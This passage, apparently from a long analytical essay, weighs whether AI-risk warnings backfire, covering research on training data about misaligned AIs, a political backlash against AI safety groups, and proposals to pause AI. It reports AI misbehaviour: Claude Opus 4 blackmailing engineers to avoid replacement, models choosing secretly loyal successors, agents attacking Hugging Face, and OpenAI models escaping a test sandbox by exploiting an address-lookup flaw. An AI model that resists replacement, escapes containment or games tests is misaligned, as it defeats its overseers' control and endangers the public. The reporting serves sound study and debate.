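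The team then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model. Tice and colleagues had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none of the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

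| Text the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad ones a small effect. Random guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% doesn't indicate a preference for misbehaving. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples made no difference. The bad examples were also roughly as long in total as 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each, far more than any one author could add.

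Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is the best evidence that existing text does some harm. But the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as hostile stories, so the result does not show how much of the harm comes from warnings. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

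Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, of the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe before release. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AIs. The model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one after the further training. But the bad examples had a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment, when the researchers added them only near the end of the initial training.

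OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a later test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, one on as many about misaligned AIs, and one on neither, then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In realistic conversations, both versions trained on the documents behaved at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three scored about the same on average. OpenAI had left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a released model might respond differently.

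Anthropic has put more of the blame on hostile stories. After tests in which Claude Opus 4 threatened engineers to avoid replacement, the company said the behavior originally came from internet text that "portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). In support, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older Claude model misbehaved more in an invented scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was falling back on general expectations about AIs. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

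But a remedy that works does not reveal the cause. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas. They think the misbehaviour arose mainly because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had not prepared it to act as an agent. If so, hostile stories matter most where a company has neglected to teach its model to behave better.

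A small amount of later training can also override a great deal of reading. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model read 190 million tokens about trading-ship dispatchers who follow an ethical charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut that to 13%, though the model still praised the charter in conversation. If stories about hostile AI work the same way, good training should be able to override them, but bad training could override the effect of good stories just as easily.

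AI Futures Project has a stake in the answer because Tice and colleagues based the successor question on its "AI 2027" scenario. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's values more than the text it first learns from, and that one more story adds very little to that text. If the effect turned out to be serious, AI companies could leave such text out of the training data, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about AI.

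That reply is largely right, because the problem comes from what a model reads, regardless of whether the warnings are true. An accurate report on the Hugging Face attack and a script about killer robots could teach a model the same behaviour. A developer can keep both away from the model while people go on reading them, although a model that knew nothing about misalignment would be less useful to researchers who study misalignment. MIRI's argument also doesn't depend on models reading stories about hostile AI. If almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to seek power, an AI that had never read about rebellion could still work that out.

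### The campaign against AI safety groups

Warnings could also provoke a political reaction that blocks sensible rules along with extreme ones. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, leading figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). The movement tries to do the most good with charitable money, and some of its donors fund AI safety research. A Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

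The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. In it, the adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI*). The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, though Amodei has said he is not a member.

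In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) looked for the people behind the campaign. He runs a nonprofit that advocates for more oversight of AI companies. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Every theme existed before the affair but spiked just after Coxon resigned.

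Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund. Other prolific critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left.

Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial interest spread the attacks widely. It does not show that anyone coordinated them, because posts would also rise suddenly if many people were reacting to the same news. He searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Some of the criticism was also false. Marcus, who agrees with the critics about "doomers", complained that people were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

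Softer language might not have prevented any of this. Coxon had written that AI "could" kill everyone. Amodei had warned against "doomerism" in an essay, and eight months later Trump's allies made him the public face of it. If opponents react to a moderate warning the same way they react to a prediction of certain doom, claims of inevitability can explain only a small part of the reaction.

The reaction had also done little visible damage by November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in midterm election spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. Opponents of strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Two of the latter groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Most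 of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction, and the 11 candidates might have lost anyway.

Even the administration did not dismiss the danger entirely. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a new government body called the Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting in October to commission a report on AI's risks, including losing control of models, and to ask for a system for reporting incidents. The campaign could still do harm later if Republicans come to see AI safety as something only Democrats want. To show that this had happened, a researcher would need to track the opinions of the same voters and legislators over several years.

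### Are the warnings marketing?

A common theme of the campaign was that AI companies promote fear for profit. Alexander describes three versions of this charge. The warnings might be advertising, since software clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do office work. They might be meant to distract from the harm the companies already do. Or the companies might want rules so strict that only a few large companies could meet them.

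Alexander's reply about independent experts and early warnings is strongest for people who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon also probably gave up millions. Alexander adds that, as a corporate plot, the warnings would be remarkably stupid. Events in September support him. Curi and Caputo reported that the attacks on Amodei worried investors just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

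This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products, but they may still use a sincere belief to their advantage. A company can honestly fear AI and still prefer rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Companies also choose how to present their findings. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make an impression. The purpose was to persuade officials rather than to advertise. But because the designers wanted a striking result, the test may not show how Claude usually behaves.

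Both sides have money at stake. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that issue warnings. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In July that group announced a $15 million effort to win over conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. On the other side, Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to the Leading the Future network, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. Brockman, OpenAI's president, would have little reason to fund people who say there is nothing to fear if frightening the public reliably enriched the company.

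### Crying wolf

Marcus also fears that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a real one. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes a related problem in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He says that many reasonable researchers he talks to hear about AI taking over, think of science fiction, and dismiss it along with other dangers, such as cheap personalised fraud, mass surveillance and widespread job losses.

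Carlini is well placed to know what his colleagues say, but he offers only his own impression. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest otherwise, since reading about extinction did not generally make people take immediate harms less seriously. But their participants were members of the public, and researchers may be quicker to dismiss a whole subject because of its wildest claim.

There is evidence from weather forecasting that false alarms can lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that American tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt icy roads with advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates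 of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. People followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave a probability.

A prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong the way a tornado warning can within an hour or so, though people may tire of it. Forecasts with dates can fail, and so can warnings about a particular model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Carlini went as Google's representative to a dinner OpenAI hosted about the model, to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. He still thinks GPT-2 did no damage. But he now says he was right for the wrong reason, because the model wasn't capable enough to hurt anyone and its successors might be.

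The false alarm over GPT-2 did not stop him from changing his mind within about five years, once models had improved. The public also still responded to a new warning after years of earlier ones. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. If campaigners had already lost their credibility, Coxon's posts should have had much less effect.

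Carlini advises beginning with dangers that listeners will accept as real. He regards AI takeover as the far end of a range that starts with fraud and surveillance, and he wants people worried about either end to work together. Someone who already believes that a model can defraud thousands of pensioners at once may find it easier to consider what a much more capable model could do.

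## Would a halt help or hinder the study of AI's dangers?

People who believe the warnings often ask for a halt. Critics reply that a halt would make AI more dangerous, because researchers learn how to make AI safe by working on the most capable models. If the critics are right, claims of certain disaster could do harm even without causing despair, by winning support for a halt that would stop the research needed to make AI safe.

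### What people have asked for

Calls for a halt differ greatly in what they would stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

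In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide treaty under which an international authority would monitor every large collection of AI chips. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone the authority does not supervise. Governments would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. If a country refused to comply, others would have to be willing to destroy its data centres.

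The institute behind the 2023 letter announced a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 134,000 people have signed it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter called for a temporary pause. Read literally, the Statement would let companies keep training better models until they came close to superintelligence. But nobody knows how close superintelligence is, so a government enforcing the ban would have to guess when to stop the training.

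After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting the training of models.

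In the newest request for a halt, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 under California's law against unfair business practices. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, using AI to improve itself, and releasing systems that can escape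 their developers' control.

| Request | What would stop | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None, though the letter wanted safety rules by then |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence anywhere | No end date | None fixed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
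| Amodei, 2026 | Nothing outright, but models would improve more slowly | He hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators confirm that safeguards are adequate |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, 2026 | New models from five American companies | Until a court ended the order | A court's decision |

Researchers could keep studying existing models under most of these proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty could be the exception, because it would ban research into better AI methods. A discovery about how models learn can make them both safer and more capable, so the ban might stop some safety work too.

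### The case for learning from frontier models

AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), arguing that pausing would make catastrophe more likely in three ways. Researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. AI might improve suddenly when the pause ended. Development would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

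Belrose's first point is based on the history of alignment research. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. She thinks they achieved little. Once they had language models, they could try a method, see where it failed and improve it. Many of the resulting methods also made models more useful, which is why she doubts that safety research can thrive while capabilities research is halted.

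The second point is that the computing power available to developers would keep growing during a halt, as chips improve and laboratories buy more of them. Suppose the amount available for one training run doubles every year. After a three-year halt, a developer could train its next model with eight times as much as before, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. A reader who debated Belrose in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agreed that this was a danger if a halt ended with no limits. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit on computing power in steps.

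Anthropic gives similar reasons for building frontier models. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Having one AI criticise another's answers, for example, requires an AI that can give useful criticism. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic writes that the company's safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology, which would make a failed training run a setback for safety as well as for business.

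Anthropic also hopes to influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. A company with no frontier model would attract fewer such people. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

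Anthropic makes its money from frontier models, so it has an interest in believing this. But events have supported the claim that some dangers appear only in capable models. GPT-3 could not have broken into Hugging Face, and if every laboratory had stopped for good at GPT-4, researchers would never have seen an attack like that.

However, the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, which would have postponed these discoveries by about that long. Belrose's argument about research is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt than against the pause she was writing about.

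### What researchers could do in the meantime

Today's models would keep running during a halt, and researchers can learn far more from them than they could from GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of serious misalignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

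That change of view removes much of the argument that a halt, at least a temporary one, would hinder research. If existing models offer almost endless discoveries, researchers will not soon run out of things to study. Amodei still opposes a halt, but mostly for other reasons. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that people can build it safely.

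What matters for safety is how much useful research people finish before dangerous models arrive. A halt adds time, but it may also make research less productive or leave less time for it afterwards:

gain from a halt = length of the halt × productivity during it − research time lost afterwards.

Suppose a halt lasts three years and safety research runs at half its usual productivity because nobody can test ideas on new models. Researchers do the equivalent of 1.5 years of ordinary work. If stockpiled chips then shorten the time from the restart to dangerous models by a year, the net gain is half a year of research. If productivity instead falls to a fifth, researchers do the equivalent of only 0.6 years of work, a net loss of 0.4 years.

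The numbers are invented, but the sum shows what the two sides need to estimate. Productivity could fall for reasons other than a lack of new models. Companies that pay for safety research out of sales might cut it if investors lost interest. Better models might also have helped with the research, as AI companies expect. But a halt could free engineers and computing power that companies now use to build the next model. The sum also treats all research as interchangeable, although work on today's models can't reveal a problem that only a stronger model has.

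The best reason to keep building is that a safety method may work on a weak model but fail on a stronger one, so Anthropic wants to test its methods on each new generation. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, this also means that a good result on one generation does not make it safe to build the next.

Learning by building is also becoming more dangerous. When researchers caught GPT-3 making things up, the worst outcome was a wrong answer. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, researchers could learn something important from each new model, but the risk could be far greater than it was three years ago.

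### What recent experiments suggest

Two pieces of research from Anthropic make it possible to check these arguments against results. Both concern models that already exist.

In their May 2026 experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' misbehaviour in a quite different test, where the model itself faced a fictional dilemma. The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training a model on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. A laboratory that looked only at the test score would have thought both methods worked.

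Researchers could have done this work during a halt, because it required no model more capable than those that already existed, only several kinds of training to compare and a second way of measuring the outcome. The result is good evidence that safety research can remain productive while capabilities are not advancing.

It also gives Belrose's side some support. Anthropic began working on the problem after Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests. If the company had stopped before building that model, its researchers might have had no such behaviour to correct. Only tests on stronger models can show whether ethical advice will still work on them. A score near zero on fictional dilemmas doesn't establish how even the older models would behave when the stakes were real.

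Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This doesn't contradict the experiments in May, because some kinds of training may carry over to new situations while others don't. Developers need to know which ones do before relying on them. They can learn a good deal by training existing models in many ways and testing each in unfamiliar situations, so poor generalisation is a strong reason to want more time.

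It is less clear whether the method would work on more capable models. If training often fails to carry over from one situation to another in the same model, developers have little reason to trust that it will work on a stronger one, which favours waiting. But a stronger model might learn the reasons behind a principle better and apply it more widely. Researchers could get a partial answer without building new models, by giving the same training to a range of existing ones and checking whether the more capable ones generalise better. If they do, the case for using more capable models in safety research improves, though the trend might not continue.

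Lindsey also reported that it had proved difficult to explain completely how a model works. The team is turning to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. One promising approach is to translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

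These difficulties confirm that people poorly understand the models they already have. They also suggest that a team confident of having ten more years might put more people on the harder project, even if it produced nothing useful in the first two. But researchers could spend ten years seeking a complete explanation of a large network and fail, because such networks may be too complicated. Time would help most with problems that researchers know how to make progress on, such as improving the monitors. Models already in use provide plenty of material for that work.

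OpenAI has tried short pauses in training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) describes an 11-day suspension that ended on 1 October. Experimental models had got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

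Those 11 days show that a frontier company can stop, fix something and start again. But OpenAI's engineers had a specific flaw to fix and could tell when they had fixed it. Nobody knows which repairs would make a superintelligence safe, so nobody can say how long a halt to make them would have to last.

### Who would have to stop, and when?

A halt could also leave the most capable models in the hands of less careful developers. How serious this is depends on who has to stop. The nonprofits' lawsuit would bind five American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. If the American companies stopped for long enough to lose their lead, the best models would come from somewhere else, and American safety researchers might not have access to them.

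Some people who want a halt accept this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

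Belrose opposes even an effective global halt because she thinks any international body strong enough to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she also counts as an existential risk. This objection is harder to answer than her point about research. A halt that covers only a few companies is easy to escape, so it would have to cover everybody, which requires intrusive powers such as those in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty. How intrusive these powers need to be depends partly on how easily inspectors can find large data centres.

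Companies would also have trouble arranging a halt among themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without help from governments. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, though the same four companies are also being sued for continuing to develop it. Florida has asked for a narrower court order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

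If frontier models are useful for research but increasingly dangerous to build, the best time to stop is just before they become too strong to control. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's actions amount to such a plan. On this account, the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then plans to use its lead over competitors to pause and work on alignment. CA23 objects that this lead will probably be less than a month. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) doubts that anyone can judge when to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down isn't enough because they don't know where the edge is.

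Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to lead on safety also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the industry's best safety practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei's example about recruits shows that rivals copy some good practices, but not that they do so fast enough to make up for the time lost to the race.

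Anthropic has so far offered a much shorter delay than Amodei says would help. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using that model to improve the next. Lifland estimates that even if the company did this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by up to five, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

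In Lifland's model, the effect of a halt also depends on which activities stop. He estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers would spend the six weeks improving their methods and would start the delayed run better prepared. The 2023 letter called for laboratories to stop training larger models for six months, but they could likewise have spent those months working out how to train them more efficiently.

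## How strong must the evidence be before a technology is halted?

Even a halt that works does some harm, because people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Many critics of AI pessimism therefore think that nobody should halt a technology without strong evidence that its harms outweigh its benefits. Amodei holds a version of this view, asking for stronger evidence of imminent danger before drastic action.

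This principle has two readings. The strict one requires strong evidence that the harm will happen, while the looser one requires only good grounds for thinking that the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. Engineers who found that a bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing this year would close it, even though it would probably stand. Their evidence would satisfy the looser reading but not the strict one.

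### Why critics ask for strong evidence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has defended "permissionless innovation" for many years. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that governments should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty. People would be free to try out new technologies without asking first, and governments would deal with any harm afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

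Thierer's main reason is that lost benefits are real losses, even though nobody sees them. If regulators delay research that would have led to a cure for a disease by 2030, a family whose child dies of it that year will never learn that doctors could have cured it. He also thinks, like Belrose, that a ban stops people from learning how to make a technology safer.

He adds that governments rarely revisit their rules. Deloitte surveyed American federal regulations in 2017 and found that agencies had never updated 68% of them and had updated another 17% only once. These figures are a good reason to doubt that a "temporary" halt would end on time. They don't show that the old rules are bad, since a rule against selling contaminated meat, for example, may need no update.

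The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) says in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that destruction is much easier to imagine than how a complicated future might work, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He gives the example of someone objecting to fire because everything will burn. If a plausible story of disaster were enough to stop a technology, people would have stopped nearly every one.

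The philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into rules in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under these rules, decision-makers should count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and judge dangers from technology no more harshly than dangers from nature. They should consider restricting an activity only if its possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. They should also plan when to reconsider each decision, which would help keep rules from going unreviewed.

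These arguments work best for harms that people can survive and correct. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue an AI company or learn from the mistake. Thierer makes an exception for such cases, accepting the most extreme controls where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He thinks autonomous weapons qualify. Because he joins these conditions with "or", a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it was neither probable nor immediate. But the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his test as whether a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", which superintelligence might not do even if it met one of the conditions in his list.

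It is also unclear how More's rules apply to superintelligence. They give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and more certain harms priority over less certain ones. Extinction from AI would be irreversible, but it is uncertain.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Thierer and More were both arguing against the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Some of these rules require very little. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government could accept the same rule for AI and still refuse to halt it, on the grounds that a halt would cost too much.

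The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be worth their cost. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity, as Stewart would for AI.

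Thierer describes an even stricter rule, under which innovators must prove that their inventions will cause no theoretical harm. The rule is easy to attack because hardly any invention could meet this standard, but few supporters of precaution would defend it. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some American and British policymakers dismiss precaution by presenting it as hostility to technology.

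The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more serious objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions have risks too, so the strong precautionary principle would forbid them as well. If a government halts AI because it might kill people, the halt might also kill people, by delaying a cancer drug or by leaving the best models to a careless rival, and nobody can prove that it won't. A government that applied the principle consistently could neither allow AI nor halt it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they apply the principle to the danger they have noticed and overlook the dangers of the remedy.

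He kept a narrower rule for catastrophes. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, governments may reasonably take special care to prevent it. But they should consider the cost and avoid creating a comparable danger. Superintelligence seems to call for such care, but a halt might create a comparable danger. Belrose, for example, thinks enforcing a global halt could lead to permanent tyranny.

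The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Neither side can prove much about superintelligence, so deciding which side must prove its case almost decides the outcome. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, say that how much people want to know before acting is likely to depend on whether they will enjoy the benefits or suffer the side effects. Shareholders in AI companies and patients waiting for a cure, for example, both have an interest in speed.

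### A low bar for attention

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, thinks the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

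Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them.

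Price thinks *Nature* made a similar mistake in 2023, when its editors dismissed stories of existential risk from AI as fearmongering in an editorial. Leading scientists had raised the concern, and the editors could not have had enough evidence to be sure that those scientists were wrong. That criticism is fair, but the comparison with Challenger is weaker, as Price partly concedes, because Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has designed a superintelligence.

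Investigating a danger should require much less evidence than halting the activity that might cause it. Emergency room doctors test almost everyone who arrives with chest pain but operate on far fewer, because surgery is much more expensive and dangerous than a blood test. Price's argument is about which dangers deserve serious attention, and it does not show that anyone should stop building AI.

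He comes close to mixing up the two bars when he suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. That limit makes sense for flights because a passenger who misses an unsafe one can take another the next day. People accept much worse odds when they have more to gain, as a patient with a fatal disease does when she agrees to a dangerous operation.

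### What a one-year halt has to achieve

A simple sum shows how far apart the two bars are. A halt is worth its cost if

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > benefits lost by waiting.

The harms and benefits of a halt can both be measured in years of world welfare, where one year is all the good in the lives of everyone now alive over twelve months. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone. The average person has about 40 years left, so the loss would be about 40 years. Suppose also that a one-year halt would lose 0.05 years of benefits, which is roughly what the world would lose if AI could have given each of the 62 million or so people who die each year another six and a half years of life. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.125 percentage points.

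Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Loss from catastrophe | Benefits lost in a one-year halt | The halt must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.05 years | 0.125 points |
| 40 years | 2 years | 5 points |
| 1,000 years | 0.05 years | 0.005 points |
| 1,000 years | 2 years | 0.2 points |

A loss of 2 suits someone who expects enormous benefits soon, such as another 260 years of life for each of those 62 million people. A loss of 1,000 suits someone who also counts future generations, and it may be far too low for anyone who thinks humanity could last millions of years.

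Research is much easier to justify than a halt. A research programme with a budget of a little over $100 million would use a millionth of a year of world welfare, if a year of welfare is worth a year of the world's economic output. If a catastrophe would destroy 40 years of welfare, the programme would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 40 million. The halt in the table that sacrifices the least welfare would have to lower that chance by one in 800, or 50,000 times as much. Someone can therefore consistently support a large research budget and oppose a halt.

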